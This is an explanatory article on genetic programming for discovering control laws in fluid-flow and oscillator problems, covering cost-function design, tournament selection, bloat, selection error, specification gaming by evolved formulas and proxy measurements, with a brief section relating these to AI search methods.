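# Genetic programming for discovering control laws, and what it shows about unintended results of search over programs

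## The control problem and what counts as unintended

Genetic programming searches for formulas or small computer programs that perform a task well. A computer writes a first batch at random, scores each one on the task, and builds the next batch by copying, altering and recombining those that scored well. Since the 1990s engineers have used it to design controllers, the rules that set what a machine's valves, motors or jets do based on its sensor measurements. The engineer supplies a way of scoring a controller, but no equation for the machine or template for the rule. The results sometimes surprise the engineer, and these surprises include discoveries, cheats and flukes.

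### The parts of a control problem

In a house with central heating, the house itself, including its air, walls and drafts, is the plant, which is the physical or simulated system to be controlled. A thermometer in the hall is the sensor, and the boiler is the actuator. The control law is the rule that sets the boiler's power from the thermometer's reading, such as "full power below 19 degrees, off above 21". To compare two such rules, the owner needs a cost function, J, which gives each rule a number, with lower being better. J could be the average squared gap between the hall temperature and 20 degrees over a day, plus a small penalty for fuel use.

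Duriez, Parezanovic and colleagues (2013), in *Attractor Control Using Machine Learning*, put the same parts into symbols:

da/dt = F(a, b),  s = H(a),  b = K(s),  with cost J = J(a, b)

The state a is the full list of numbers that describe the plant at one instant (the temperature of every room and wall). F is the physics, which determines how the state changes given the commands b. H determines the sensor readings s, which usually capture far less than the whole state. The task is to find the control law K that makes J smallest, so the unknown is a whole function. Cornejo Maceda, Lusseyran and Noack (2022), in *xMLC*, the manual for a software toolkit, describe this as a hard, non-convex problem, in which a law can beat every similar law and still be far from the best one. They let K depend on functions of time as well as on sensor readings. A law that uses only the clock, like a boiler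 on a timer, is called open-loop forcing and is the usual benchmark that a feedback law has to beat.

A toy plant from the 2013 paper shows why anyone would want to do without a model. It consists of two oscillators. One, with state (a₁, a₂), is unstable and swings ever wider from rest until it saturates. The other, (a₃, a₄), settles down by itself, and the command b pushes only on this stable one. The aim is to quiet the unstable oscillator, whose growth rate is

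σ₁ = 0.1 − (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²)

Control engineers commonly linearize such equations by dropping the squared terms near the resting point. Here, that leaves a constant growth rate of 0.1 and two unconnected oscillators, so in linear theory b cannot affect the unstable one. With the squared terms kept, shaking the stable oscillator until the sum of squares passes 0.1 makes the other's growth rate negative. Duriez and colleagues set J to the time average of a₁² + a₂² + 0.01b² and ran up to 50 generations of 1,000 candidate laws. The winning law shakes the stable oscillator as soon as the unstable one starts to move, then does almost nothing, and it uses less energy than the best periodic shaking.

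Duriez, Parezanović and colleagues (2015) had already worked out the shaking trick from the equations, so the physics that the formula exploits was not new to them. The formula itself looks unexpected, though. As printed in *Feedback Control of Turbulent Shear Flows by Genetic Programming*, it is a sprawling product of fractions, sines and hyperbolic tangents that nobody would have written.

Turbulent air and water pose the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Pushing a turbulent flow at one frequency changes its motion at many others. Fluid dynamicists call this effect frequency crosstalk, and linear theory cannot represent it. A control model would have to reproduce it and still be small enough to run in real time. Building such a model is a large unsolved challenge, according to the 2015 paper.

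### Four problems that go by one name

Engineers bring machine learning to control in four situations, which differ in what somebody already knows.

Sometimes the form of the control law is known and only its numbers need to be found. For example, a homeowner may have decided to turn the heating on below temperature x and off above temperature y, but still need values for x and y. An industrial equivalent is the PID controller, which computes a weighted sum of the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. A search procedure has to choose the three weights.

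In a regression problem of the first kind, the engineer has examples of correct commands, such as a skilled caretaker's log of boiler settings, and fits a function to them. For fluid flows, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2018) note in *Jet mixing optimization using machine learning control* that such examples may come from an optimal-control calculation on the full equations of fluid motion. In a laboratory experiment, there is no such calculation to copy from.

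In a regression problem of the second kind, nobody knows the correct command for any reading. The engineer can only run a law and read off J. Wu and colleagues call the distinction between the two kinds subtle, but it has a large practical effect. Without a correct command there is no error to reduce, so many standard fitting methods cannot be used. Genetic programming still works because it needs only a ranking of candidates.

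Reinforcement learning adjusts a control law as rewards come in and can keep doing so for as long as the plant runs. Genetic programming control separates learning from use. In *Drag reduction of a car model by linear genetic programming control* (2016), each candidate law runs in a fast inner loop for a set time T and gets one score at the end. A slow outer loop uses these scores to propose new candidates. *Closed-loop separation control over a sharp edge ramp using Genetic Programming* (2015) adds that engineers can disconnect the outer loop once they have their best law, which then runs unchanged.

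These last two problems are more alike than a list suggests. Reinforcement learning also works without correct answers, and engineers can freeze its result too. *Stabilization of the fluidic pinball with gradient-enriched machine learning control* (2020) cites nonlinear feedback laws learned by each method, and Cornejo Maceda and colleagues report that early comparisons found roughly similar performance. The methods differ in the information they receive. Genetic programming typically gets one number per trial, while reinforcement learning can use rewards from within the trial to work out which actions helped. Wu and colleagues' statement that neural networks typically need guidance on the correct output applies to ordinary fitting but not to networks trained on reward.

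### What the designer still decides

People still make many choices when a method requires "no model and no known structure," as the jet experiment of Wu and colleagues shows. Air left a 20-millimeter nozzle, and the team wanted it to mix faster with the surrounding air. They chose one actuator, a tiny side jet behind a valve that could only open or close, and held its flow at the rate that earlier work had found best. They chose two sensors, hot wires that measure air speed, and placed them three and five nozzle diameters downstream. Candidate control laws could use the four arithmetic operations, squares, sines, hyperbolic tangents, logarithms and exponentials. For the cost function, the team divided the average speed at the farther wire by the speed at the nozzle, reasoning that a jet slows down as it mixes. Each trial lasted five seconds, long enough to rank the candidates roughly, and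 every trial ran at the same flow speed.

Earlier knowledge also shaped the search in less obvious ways. Previous experiments had found that pulsing the side jet at 67 hertz worked well, and the team used that period to separate the sensor signals into average and fluctuation. For open-loop laws, they gave the search nine frequencies to choose from, including 67 hertz. The winning law used that frequency alone. It improved on the earlier work mostly by opening the valve for 7 percent of each cycle instead of 15. The search found this improvement in about 400 trials, but the designers had supplied the frequency.

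Some of these choices have little theory behind them. In an article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Cornejo Maceda, Lusseyran and Noack concede that no precise method exists for choosing the number, type and location of sensors and actuators; they leave it to "engineering wisdom". They warn in their manual that the laws found depend strongly on the operations and inputs supplied. The laws also depend on operating conditions, so in the manual's worked example, another simulated oscillator, they test each candidate from four starting positions and average the scores. This prevents a law from being selected because it suits only one position.

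The most consequential choice is J itself, including how heavily it weights secondary quantities such as fuel use. Duriez and colleagues remarked in 2013 that although the method needs no model, designers who know more about the system can write a better cost function. Designers therefore still need to understand the system to choose J, and a mistake in J is harder to spot because there is no equation to check it against.

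### Where the method came from

Researchers bred controllers with genetic programming before they applied the method to fluids. Koza and Keane (1990), in *Cart centering and broom balancing by genetically breeding populations*, bred programs that read the state of a cart, or of a cart with a broom balanced on it, and returned a command to push at full force one way or the other. Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992) is the standard book on the method. According to the bookseller TextbookRush's contents list, it has one chapter on "error-driven" evolution, for fitting formulas to data, and another on "cost-driven" evolution, for control. This division is already close to the one between problems where the correct commands are known and problems where only the cost is known. Dracopoulos and Kent (1997), in *Genetic Programming for Prediction and Control*, applied the method to keeping a satellite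 pointed the right way.

Fluid dynamicists arrived at genetic programming control separately. The 2013 paper reported first results from an experiment with two streams of air mixing behind a plate. *Closed-loop control of an experimental mixing layer using machine learning control* (2014) gave a fuller account and said that, as far as the group knew, no other group had used the method in flow control. The 2015 paper made a broader claim that, as far as the group knew, nobody had used genetic programming for model-free control of dynamical systems before. That claim is hard to defend given Koza and Keane's carts and the satellite work. The group later corrected the record. Wu and colleagues credit Dracopoulos and Kent, and Cornejo Maceda and colleagues write that flow researchers "re-invented" the method under the name machine learning control. Most of this literature uses "genetic programming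 control" and "machine learning control" to mean the same thing, including the textbook *Machine Learning Control* by Duriez, Brunton and Noack (2017).

The manual lists 24 applications, from simulated oscillators to truck models in wind tunnels, and gives ten generations of 100 candidates as a typical run. It also states that the method has consistently outperformed other optimized control laws. Noack and a large group of collaborators ran many of those studies and wrote both the manual and the textbook. Because this assessment comes largely from the method's developers, the individual measurements are better evidence than the summary.

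### Discoveries, cheats and flukes

Suppose the owner of the house lets the search control the radiator valves as well as the boiler. The search runs all winter and produces a rule that has an excellent score and looks strange. At least three different things may have happened, and people call all of them "unintended".

The score may be a fluke, perhaps because the rule was tried on a mild, windless day. This is selection error, in which noise or a lucky trial makes a candidate look better than it is. Running the law again shows whether the low cost comes back. Searches are prone to this error because they pick the best of many noisy measurements. If 100 laws were equally good and each measured cost carried independent, normally distributed noise, the best-looking one would on average appear about two and a half standard deviations better than it was. The error also affects later generations,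 because the lucky law becomes a parent. In the 2015 paper, Duriez and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the five best laws five times each and averaging.

A control law can also earn a genuine score without doing what the designer wanted. A rule that sent all the hot water to the radiator under the hall thermometer would hold the hall at 20 degrees while the bedrooms froze. This is specification gaming, in which a law scores well on the measured objective but violates the designer's intent. The term does not imply that the law itself has any intent. A law falls into this category if the designer, seeing what it does apart from J, would reject it even though the score holds up. Judging this takes evidence that the score does not contain. In the jet experiment, a law that merely bent the jet away from the wire would have lowered J without mixing anything. Wu and colleagues had evidence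 against this in smoke photographs, which showed the jet's unmixed core ending after about two diameters, compared with at least four for the uncontrolled jet.

In the remaining case, the unintended result is welcome. The rule fires the boiler in short bursts before dawn, the walls store the heat, and the whole house is comfortable on less fuel. This is an unanticipated mechanism, which means that the designer, once told how the law works, would keep it and admit to not having thought of it. The 2015 paper reports such "novel actuation mechanisms" in its flow experiments. The toy oscillators would not qualify, since the team knew the mechanism in advance.

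The tests work best in that order, since there is little point in explaining a score that will not repeat. They still leave some cases unclear. A law that works at the only flow speed tried but fails at another will pass any number of repeat trials at that speed, so it is not a fluke in the sense above, but "gaming" seems a strong word for it. It is probably best to count the trial conditions as part of the specification and to blame the specification. Intent can also be vague until a strange result forces the designer to decide what they wanted.

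### From control laws to AI systems

The record of genetic programming may show what search by score does in AI systems, because developers of those systems also face problems in which they can grade a result without being able to write down the correct one. This is regression of the second kind at a far larger scale. But "AI systems" covers at least two procedures that need separate answers. In one, a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic evaluator decides which versions to keep. This is still a search over programs, but the changes are far better informed than random mutations. In the other, training on reward adjusts the weights of a neural network in small gradient steps, and nobody ends up with a formula to read. Selection error should carry over to any procedure that keeps the best of many noisy scores. Results that depend on how pieces of formulas recombine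 are much less likely to carry over, especially to a neural network, which has no such pieces to swap.

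## How genetic programming searches for a control law

Genetic programming control tests its candidate laws in batches. Practitioners call each batch a generation and each law in it an individual.

### Writing the first generation

The engineer first lists the operations, sensor readings and constants that the computer may use to build a formula. For their simulated oscillators, Duriez and colleagues allowed the four arithmetic operations, the sine, the exponential, the logarithm and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Random formulas soon divide by zero or take the logarithm of a negative number, so the engineer also redefines division and the logarithm to return a number for every input. In *Linear genetic programming control for strongly nonlinear dynamics with frequency crosstalk* (2017), Li, Noack and colleagues treat any denominator smaller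 than 0.01 as 0.01 and take the logarithm of the absolute value. The output must also fit the hardware, so if a valve can only open or close, for example, a positive output opens it and any other output closes it.

The computer stores each formula as an expression tree. Suppose a heating controller has two readings: s₁ is the number of degrees by which the hall is too cold, and s₂ is how fast the hall is warming. One possible law sets the boiler's power to 2 × s₁ − tanh(s₂). It heats harder the colder the hall is, and eases off if the hall is already warming. In the tree, each operation sits above the things it acts on:

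```
       −
     /   \
    ×    tanh
   / \     |
  2   s₁   s₂
```

To grow a random tree, the computer starts at the top and picks an element from the list. If the element is an operation, the computer picks something for it to act on, and repeats this down the tree until every branch ends in a reading or a constant. Duriez and colleagues kept the first trees between two and six levels deep. They made half of these trees dense, with every branch reaching the same depth, and let the rest be sparser.

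Some of these laws are not worth testing on the plant. Duriez and colleagues discard any law that is already in the generation. Comparing the written formulas would miss that s₁ + s₂ and s₂ + s₁ are the same law, so the toolkit of Cornejo Maceda and colleagues gives every law the same random readings and replaces any law whose outputs match an earlier law's.

Other laws do nothing, or push the actuator to its limit and leave it there. In the oscillator run of Duriez and colleagues, large families of both kinds survived throughout. *Drag reduction of a car model by linear genetic programming control* screened them out by first running each law on a recording of the uncontrolled flow. If the law kept the air valves shut throughout, or open throughout, it could be given a high cost without a test. This is almost certainly safe for shut valves, since a law that does not act on the uncontrolled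 flow will leave it uncontrolled. It is less safe for open valves, because blowing changes the flow and the law might then respond to the change. Constant blowing can also be hard to beat. Duriez and colleagues wanted to raise wall friction on one wind-tunnel ramp, where earlier work had found that constant blowing produced more friction than any other forcing. The screen saves time, but it is another way the designer limits which laws the search can find.

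### Testing and ranking

In the car experiment, each remaining law then controlled the plant for 10 seconds, and the equipment took about 6 more seconds to save the data and refill its air reservoir. The computer sorts the generation by J and from then on uses only the order. The size of the difference in J between two laws therefore has no effect, and replacing a positive J with its logarithm or its cube would not change the run.

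J therefore need not be smooth or even continuous, as it must be for methods that follow its slope. In work on a simulated chaotic system, Duriez and colleagues set J to the largest number the computer could represent whenever a law drove the system out of bounds. That jump would ruin a slope calculation, but in genetic programming it only ranks the law last. The actual values of J matter only when the best laws are re-tested, because J is then averaged over repeated tests.

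### Choosing parents by tournament

To pick a parent for the next generation, the computer draws a few laws at random and takes the one with the lowest J. This is a tournament. Suppose a generation has n laws, ranked from 1 for the lowest cost to n for the highest, and each tournament has p entrants. A law at rank i that enters a tournament wins it if all p − 1 rivals rank below it. Of the n − 1 other laws, n − i do, so its chance of winning is

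((n − i)/(n − 1))^(p − 1)

The formula treats the rivals as independent draws, which is accurate enough when n is much larger than p.

Duriez and colleagues used tournaments of seven laws (p = 7) throughout. In a generation of 500, the law at rank 50 has a chance of (450/499)⁶, or about 0.54, of winning a tournament it enters. At rank 250 the chance is about 0.016. The computer holds 500 tournaments, so each law enters seven on average. The top law can expect about seven wins and the law at rank 50 about four, while the law at rank 250 has roughly a one in nine chance of winning any. Laws from the better half of the generation win 127 of every 128 tournaments.

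The top law gets its seven wins regardless of the size of its lead. Duriez and colleagues accept slower progress because rewarding larger leads could let one law crowd out the rest almost at once. Crowding still happens, but it takes longer. If a law's offspring also come top, seven carriers of its material become 49 and then 343. By the team's rough formula, which allows for the share of offspring that come from crossover, a consistently top-ranked law could have pieces in more than 200 of the 500 laws after three generations. A lucky measurement therefore does far more damage at the top of the ranking than in the middle.

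### Copying, mutating and crossing over

The computer copies the best law, or sometimes the best few, unchanged into the next generation. This step, called elitism, keeps them from being lost by chance. Tournament winners fill the remaining places. The computer copies some of these winners unchanged, which is called replication, and alters the others by mutation or crossover.

In a mutation, the computer cuts a random branch off a tree and grows a new random branch in its place. It might replace tanh(s₂) in the heating law with s₂ × s₂:

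```
       −
     /   \
    ×      ×
   / \    / \
  2   s₁ s₂  s₂
```

The new law, 2 × s₁ − s₂², cuts the heat when the hall is warming fast, but also when it is cooling fast. Anyone who knew what s₂ stood for would have avoided this mistake. The mutation step doesn't use the meaning of the readings, so only a test on the plant can eliminate the law.

Crossover takes two winners and swaps a random branch of one with a random branch of the other. Here the heating law (A) exchanges 2 × s₁ for the sin(s₂) of a second law (B):

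```
     Law A             Law B             Child 1            Child 2

       −                 ×                  −                  ×
     /   \             /   \              /   \              /   \
    ×    tanh        sin   0.5          sin   tanh          ×    0.5
   / \     |          |                  |      |          / \
  2   s₁   s₂         s₂                 s₂     s₂        2   s₁
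```

Child 1 no longer uses s₁, so a hall that stays at 12 degrees gets no heat. Child 2 simplifies to s₁, which heats in proportion to the shortfall and is a reasonable thermostat. Part of it came from law B, which would have been useless in any house.

Duriez and colleagues describe mutation as exploring and crossover as refining. This fits the later part of a run better than the beginning. Once one family of laws dominates, crossover mostly combines near relatives and produces small variations. Early on, the parents have little in common, and their children can be as novel as any mutant. *Stabilization of the fluidic pinball with gradient-enriched machine learning control* makes this point in explaining why it relies on crossover to find new kinds of law.

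### Settings, stopping and time

The table gives the settings for six plants. The settings for the car model come from the drag-reduction study, and the rest come from Duriez and colleagues. Replication accounts for the remaining 10 percent in every row.

| Plant | Laws per generation | Mutation | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two oscillators (simulated) | 1,000 | 30% | 60% |
| Two mixing streams of air | 1,000, then 100 | 25% | 65% |
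| Step in a water tunnel | 500 | 20% | 70% |
| Ramp in a wind tunnel in Lille | 500 | 25% | 65% |
| Ramp in a wind tunnel in Orléans | 100 | 20% | 70% |
| Car model in a wind tunnel | 50 | 40% | 50% |

Experimenters use small generations because a laboratory has one wind tunnel and has to test the laws one at a time. With 1,000 tests available, an engineer could test one generation of 1,000, which is pure random sampling, or 20 generations of 50, which allows many rounds of improvement. Duriez and colleagues also recommend more mutation in experiments, at 25 to 50 percent, partly to make up for the variety that a small generation lacks. Their own four experiments used 20 to 25 percent, which is less than their simulations used, so those experiments did not test most of the recommended range.

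It is unclear how much the settings matter. Cornejo Maceda and colleagues write that typical applications seem to need no tuning. The best support comes from the fluidic pinball study, which tested many combinations of rates on a simple simulated oscillator, with 100 runs for each. A mix of 60 percent crossover, 30 percent mutation and 10 percent replication was among the best and most consistent, though the test used only one easy system. Genetic algorithms are a related method that evolves lists of numbers, such as the weights of a PID controller. By contrast, their success depends critically on the population size and the number of generations, according to *GA-Agent* (2026), which uses a language model to choose both.

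A run ends when J reaches zero, when the best and average costs stop improving, or when the laboratory time runs out. The oscillator run stopped after 35 of its 50 permitted generations. On the car model, the team stopped one search after four generations because half of the laws had nearly the same low cost. A better law could still exist in both cases. Duriez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove an evolved law optimal, and say they wanted one that works well enough.

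Testing eight generations of 500 laws in the water tunnel took a week, or about two and a half minutes per law if the tunnel ran day and night. Air moves faster, so Duriez and colleagues put a wind-tunnel run with generations of 50 at around eight hours. The car team tested about five generations of that size in under two hours, including re-tests.

On three simulated oscillators, Li and colleagues' genetic programming search needed 25,000 tests to find the best frequency and strength of periodic forcing, whereas a plain scan of the options at equal precision would have needed 401,000. But a scan is about the slowest way to find two numbers. In the fluidic pinball, a simulated stream flowing past three cylinders that the controller can spin, a simpler optimizer settled the two numbers of a periodic forcing in 74 tests. Genetic programming is worth the extra tests when the form of the law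 is unknown, and a two-number problem does not show that advantage.

### Why the formulas grow

Child 2 above uses five elements to compute s₁. Such padding tends to accumulate over a run, so the trees grow from one generation to the next without a matching fall in J. Genetic programmers call this bloat. Duriez and colleagues expect this growth, so they start with shallow trees.

Formulas bloat partly because any given function can be written as a few short formulas or endlessly many long ones, and J usually includes no penalty for length. Useless elements also protect a law from damage, since most random changes that affect a working law's behavior make it worse. Suppose a law has 5 elements that matter and 15 that do not, such as a branch that another part of the formula multiplies by zero. About three in four random changes will land in the useless part and leave the law's behavior unchanged.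 A lean law with the same J lacks this protection, so more of its offspring fail. After enough generations, padded laws outnumber lean ones, even though padding never improved a score. Bloat is thus an unintended result that comes from the way the search makes its changes rather than from anything in J.

The winning laws show it. The best open-loop law that Li and colleagues evolved for their three oscillators was

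b = −0.37 sin(−0.18 sin(π²t))

The sine of a small number is almost the number itself, so this expression is very nearly 0.067 sin(π²t), an ordinary periodic forcing. The oscillator law of Duriez and colleagues contains a division by cos(3.053), which equals −0.996, so the division does little more than change the sign. The method's developers recommend it over neural networks partly because an engineer can read the result, but the engineer usually has to simplify it first.

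The common remedy is to limit the size of the laws. Li and colleagues capped theirs at 100 operations. Duriez and colleagues mention that the designer can also add a penalty for complexity to J, but must then decide how much performance to give up for a shorter formula.

Code growth can be useful rather than bloat. In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly revised a controller until its code was 7.3 times its original length. The researchers attribute the growth to a more structured use of measurements of the target and the surrounding flow. Code length alone doesn't show whether the added code helps, but deleting a piece and running the controller again shows whether that piece affects J.

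### Laws as lists of instructions

Linear genetic programming, which Li and colleagues and the car team used, replaces the tree with a list of simple instructions. The word "linear" refers to the list, and the laws themselves can be as nonlinear as before. Each instruction takes numbers from one or two memory slots, called registers, and writes the result to another. For the heating law, r₁ and r₂ start with the readings s₁ and s₂, r₃ starts at zero and will hold the command to the boiler, and r₄ holds the constant 2:

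```
r₁ := r₄ × r₁      r₁ now holds 2 × s₁
r₂ := tanh(r₂)     r₂ now holds tanh(s₂)
r₃ := r₁ − r₂      r₃ now holds the command
r₂ := r₁ + r₂      no effect on r₃
```

The computer stores each line as four integers: two for the registers it reads, one for the operation and one for the register it writes to. So a law is a small table of integers, with one row per line. Mutation changes entries in the table, and crossover swaps rows between two tables.

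Even small tables allow too many laws to test them all. With six registers, two of them reserved for constants, and five operations, a line can take 6 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 720 forms. Five lines therefore allow 720⁵, or about 190 trillion, combinations, although many of these describe the same law.

The last line of the heating example is dead code, so it has no effect on the command. If a mutation changes its destination from r₂ to r₃, the command becomes 2 × s₁ + tanh(s₂), and the boiler works harder when the hall is already warming. Idle lines can thus hold code that a later change activates. Cornejo Maceda and colleagues consider them important for building useful structures, and the car team chose the linear form partly because idle lines protect the working ones. Both teams still limit the number of lines.

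Li and colleagues note that any law written as a tree can also be written as a list, and vice versa. The advantage of a list is mostly convenience. A tree produces one output, while a list can reuse intermediate results and leave commands for several actuators in several registers. Their study also let laws combine sensor readings with clock signals. On the three oscillators, J fell from 1 without control to 0.031 with the best simple periodic forcing, 0.0038 with sensor feedback, and 0.0025 with feedback combined with clock signals. Since a tree could have expressed the same laws, these improvements came from the richer inputs and not from the list format.

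### Adding downhill steps

Plain genetic programming is better at finding a promising kind of control law than at refining it. Late in a run, it uses many tests on near-copies of the best law so far. The fluidic pinball study addresses this by alternating between two ways of making new laws.

The search starts with 100 random laws. It then makes 50 by mutation and crossover, drawing parents from every law tested so far, not just the latest generation. The next 50 come from a method called downhill simplex, which treats the ten best laws as the corners of a shape. The method steps from the worst of the ten through the average of the other nine to a point the same distance beyond it. If the law at that point beats all the others, the method tries a point twice as far out. If the law is no better than the worst, the method tries a point halfway between the worst law and the average, and if that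 fails too, it pulls all the corners toward the best one. Every law made this way is a weighted sum of the original ten, so each step changes the weights.

A weighted sum has no instruction list, so mutation and crossover cannot operate on it. The computer therefore runs a second, internal round of genetic programming to find an instruction list that approximates the sum on random inputs. This is a regression problem of the first kind, because the sum supplies the correct outputs, and it requires no tests on the plant.

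The method its developers call "gradient-enriched" infers which way is downhill by comparing costs, without computing a gradient, so it still needs only the order of the costs. Unlike plain ranking, though, a downhill step relies on the assumption that laws close to a good law also tend to be good.

On the pinball, both versions began with the same 100 random laws and had 1,000 tests. The goal was to bring the flow close to a particular steady state, scored so that no control gives 1 and lower is better. The plain version reached 0.36 within 300 tests, made no progress for hundreds more and finished at 0.33. The enriched version reached 0.26 after 250 tests and 0.20 after 800. The difference is large, but the study shows only one run of each version on a single plant, and both methods depend on chance. The enriched version's winning law is also harder to read because it is a weighted sum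 of 14 separate laws, three of which account for most of its effect.

Newer software uses the same combination. *Fast and robust parametric and functional learning with Hybrid Genetic Optimisation (HyGO)* (Robledo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolbox that can either tune the numbers in a fixed control law or evolve the law itself. To evolve a law, it alternates genetic programming with downhill simplex steps. In a simulation of air jets at the back of a simplified car, it cut drag by more than 20 percent. The software's download page, PyPI's *HYGO*, also lists CMA-ES, which uses the best candidates so far to choose the directions in which to vary the numbers next. These tools still make mutations at random, whereas *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) has language models propose the changes.

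## What the cost function asks for and what it leaves out

Genetic programming ranks control laws by J alone, so a quality that J omits has no influence on which laws survive. Most designers start from two qualities, good behavior of the plant and low effort by the actuator, and add them:

J = Jₐ + γJ_b

Here Jₐ measures performance, J_b measures what actuation consumes, such as compressed air or electricity, and γ is a weight the designer picks. Without J_b, a law that ran a pump at full power would score better than one that performed almost as well on half the power.

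### Choosing the weight

Suppose an engineer pumps water through a slot to shrink a region of swirling flow behind an obstacle. Let s be the fraction of the region that remains and b the average pumping effort, and let J = s + w·b². Two invented laws compete:

| Law | s | b | J at w = 1.5 | J at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.417 | 0.272 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.431 | 0.210 |

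Law B leaves half as much swirl as law A but uses about a quarter more effort. The two laws have equal cost when the weight on effort is about 1.31. Law A has a slightly lower cost at a weight of 1.5, and law B has a clearly lower cost at 0.5. Repeated tests cannot reveal a badly chosen weight, because at 1.5 they would only confirm that law A has the lower cost.

Theory offers little help in choosing how heavily to weight actuation against performance. Duriez and colleagues call the weight arbitrary in their experiment on a step in a water tunnel. They chose 1.5 by comparing the best open-loop forcing's performance with the actuation it used, so they judged the new method by a trade-off taken from the old one.

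A weight can also turn out not to match the designers' own judgment. On the ramp in Orléans, J combined wall friction, pressure along the ramp and air use. The evolved law scored 0.32, which is worse than the 0.291 of the best open-loop forcing. Duriez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method consistently beat the alternatives. In this case they point out that the evolved law shortened the region of separated flow by about the same amount while its jets injected 17 percent less momentum. If saving air mattered that much, J should have weighted it more heavily. (One of the weights may be a misprint, since the printed formula gives the uncontrolled flow a cost of about 1.05 and the results list 50.4.)

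### Maximizing chaos at three prices

The effect of the weight is easiest to see in a simulation where Duriez and colleagues varied it and kept everything else the same. The plant was the Lorenz system, three short equations that can produce chaos:

da₁/dt = σ(a₂ − a₁)
da₂/dt = a₁(ρ − a₃) − a₂
da₃/dt = a₁a₂ − βa₃ + b

With the team's settings (σ = 10, β = 8/3, ρ = 20), the system is not chaotic if left alone. The aim was to make it as chaotic as possible, since chaos stirs well, which might be useful in combustion. The team measured chaos by the leading Lyapunov exponent, λ₁. If two copies of the system start a tiny distance apart, the gap between them grows by a factor of about e^λ₁ per unit of time. The cost was

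J = exp(−λ₁) + γ × (time average of b²)

Each search ran for 50 generations of 1,000 laws.

| Weight γ | λ₁ of the winning law | Growth of a small gap per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.715 | about 2 times |
| 0.01 | 2.072 | about 8 times |
| 0 | 17.613 | about 45 million times |

For comparison, the textbook chaotic Lorenz system, with ρ = 28 and no control, has an exponent of 0.905.

With either penalty, the winning law was a constant times a₃ plus another constant. Such a law turns the plant into another Lorenz system with different values of β and ρ, so the search had in effect found better values for two existing parameters. Without a penalty, the winning law was a complicated function of all three states, and the controlled system moved on a different scale from the original.

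The shape of J accounts for the jump. The term exp(−λ₁) can't fall below zero. At γ = 1 the winning law had brought it down to 0.49, so more chaos could offset at most 0.49 of extra b². At γ = 0.01 the remaining 0.13 could offset about 13. At γ = 0 J had no penalty for actuation, so any increase in chaos lowered J, no matter how much actuation it took. The team chose the three weights to show how the definition of J changes the problem, so the last result is a demonstration and not a failure. An engineer with a real mixer would still have to check whether the hardware could withstand such a law.

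### Guarding against runaway solutions

λ₁ can be large without chaos. Suppose the law is b = 20a₃ and the system starts with a₁ and a₂ at zero. Then a₃ grows at a rate of 20 − 8/3, or about 17.3, and the gap between any two copies of the system grows at the same rate. This exponent is almost as high as the best one in the table, but the system goes off to infinity without any mixing.

Duriez and colleagues wanted destabilization "within prescribed bounds", so they gave the worst possible score to any law that makes the sum of the three Lyapunov exponents zero or more, or that lets the state leave a set range. The sum is the rate at which a small cloud of starting points expands in volume. For the uncontrolled system it is −(σ + 1 + β), or about −13.7. The law b = 20a₃ raises it to 6.3 and so gets the worst score.

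A negative sum does not guarantee that the state stays bounded, though the team treats the two as equivalent. Only the limit on the state rules out the law b = 13a₃, for example. The sum for this law is about −0.7, but a₃ grows without bound at a rate of 10.3 because the cloud stretches in one direction while it shrinks faster in the others.

A guard of this kind puts part of the designer's intent into J in advance. It works only against bad solutions that the team foresaw, such as runaway ones.

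### Blowing less on the Lille ramp

Penalties can also work as intended. In the Lille wind tunnel, air separates from the surface behind a sharp ramp, and small jets upstream can make it reattach. Three hot films, heated sensors on the surface, measured the wall friction. Duriez and colleagues scaled each reading s so that it was 0 without control and 1 under constant blowing, the forcing that gives the most friction. The cost was

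J = 1/(mean of s² over the three sensors) + 2 × (fraction of time the valves are open)²

where each s is an average over the trial. Constant blowing therefore scores 1 + 2 = 3 by construction. The evolved laws scored about a third less and kept the valves open about 70 percent of the time. Several separate attempts reached the same operating point.

The evolved laws produced somewhat less friction than constant blowing. With J at 2, the formula suggests a friction reading of about 0.99 if the valves were open for exactly 70 percent of the time, and about 0.93 if they were open for 65 percent. The last third of the air therefore added very little friction, and most engineers would be glad to save that air.

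The comparison makes genetic programming look better than it should, though. Constant blowing was the best open-loop forcing by friction, but the evolved laws were scored on J, which gives constant blowing the largest possible penalty. Duriez and colleagues report that the frequency of blowing hardly matters on this ramp and that friction rises steadily with the share of time the valves are open. A timer that opened the valves 70 percent of the time might therefore have scored nearly as well as the evolved laws. The penalty clearly moved the result away from constant blowing, but the experiment gives much weaker evidence that the search found anything a timer could not do.

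### Measurements that stand in for the goal

Jₐ rarely measures exactly what the designer wants. The Lille team wanted attached flow and used friction as a proxy for it, because friction is easy to measure and usually changes along with the goal. Hot films respond to the strength of the friction but not its direction, so in principle air rushing backward along the wall could also earn a good score. The team had checked in earlier experiments that the direction did not matter, and images of the flow confirmed that the evolved law had greatly reduced the separation.

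Duriez and colleagues placed 24 hot wires across two streams of air mixing behind a plate. They added up the strength of the velocity fluctuations at all the wires and divided the sum by the largest single value. The result, W, is roughly the width of the fluctuating region, and the cost function J was 1/W. Because W is a ratio, a control law that halved the fluctuations everywhere would leave J unchanged, although the streams would probably mix less.

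In their jet experiment, Wu and colleagues used a proxy with a longer track record, the average speed on the jet's centerline five nozzle diameters downstream. Earlier work had found that the loss of speed there roughly tracks an equivalent width of the jet, √(R_H × R_V), where R_H and R_V are its half-widths in two perpendicular planes. The cost function J had no penalty for actuation, but this did little harm because the team had fixed the side jet's air supply beforehand.

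A jet that spreads evenly can give the same geometric mean as one that spreads a lot in one plane and hardly at all in the other. The winning law produced the uneven kind by making the jet flap from side to side. The smoke photographs show wide spreading in the plane of the side jet and no increase in sideways mixing in the other plane.

Whether the law does what was intended depends on its use. Wu and colleagues mention carrier aircraft, where a flapping exhaust jet helps keep the tail from burning after landing, and the law looks like a success for that purpose. They also mention polymer production, where a jet has to mix additives into the main stream quickly. A manufacturer who needed the additives spread evenly might reject the law, even though J would be the same.

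### An exact optimum with no safety margin

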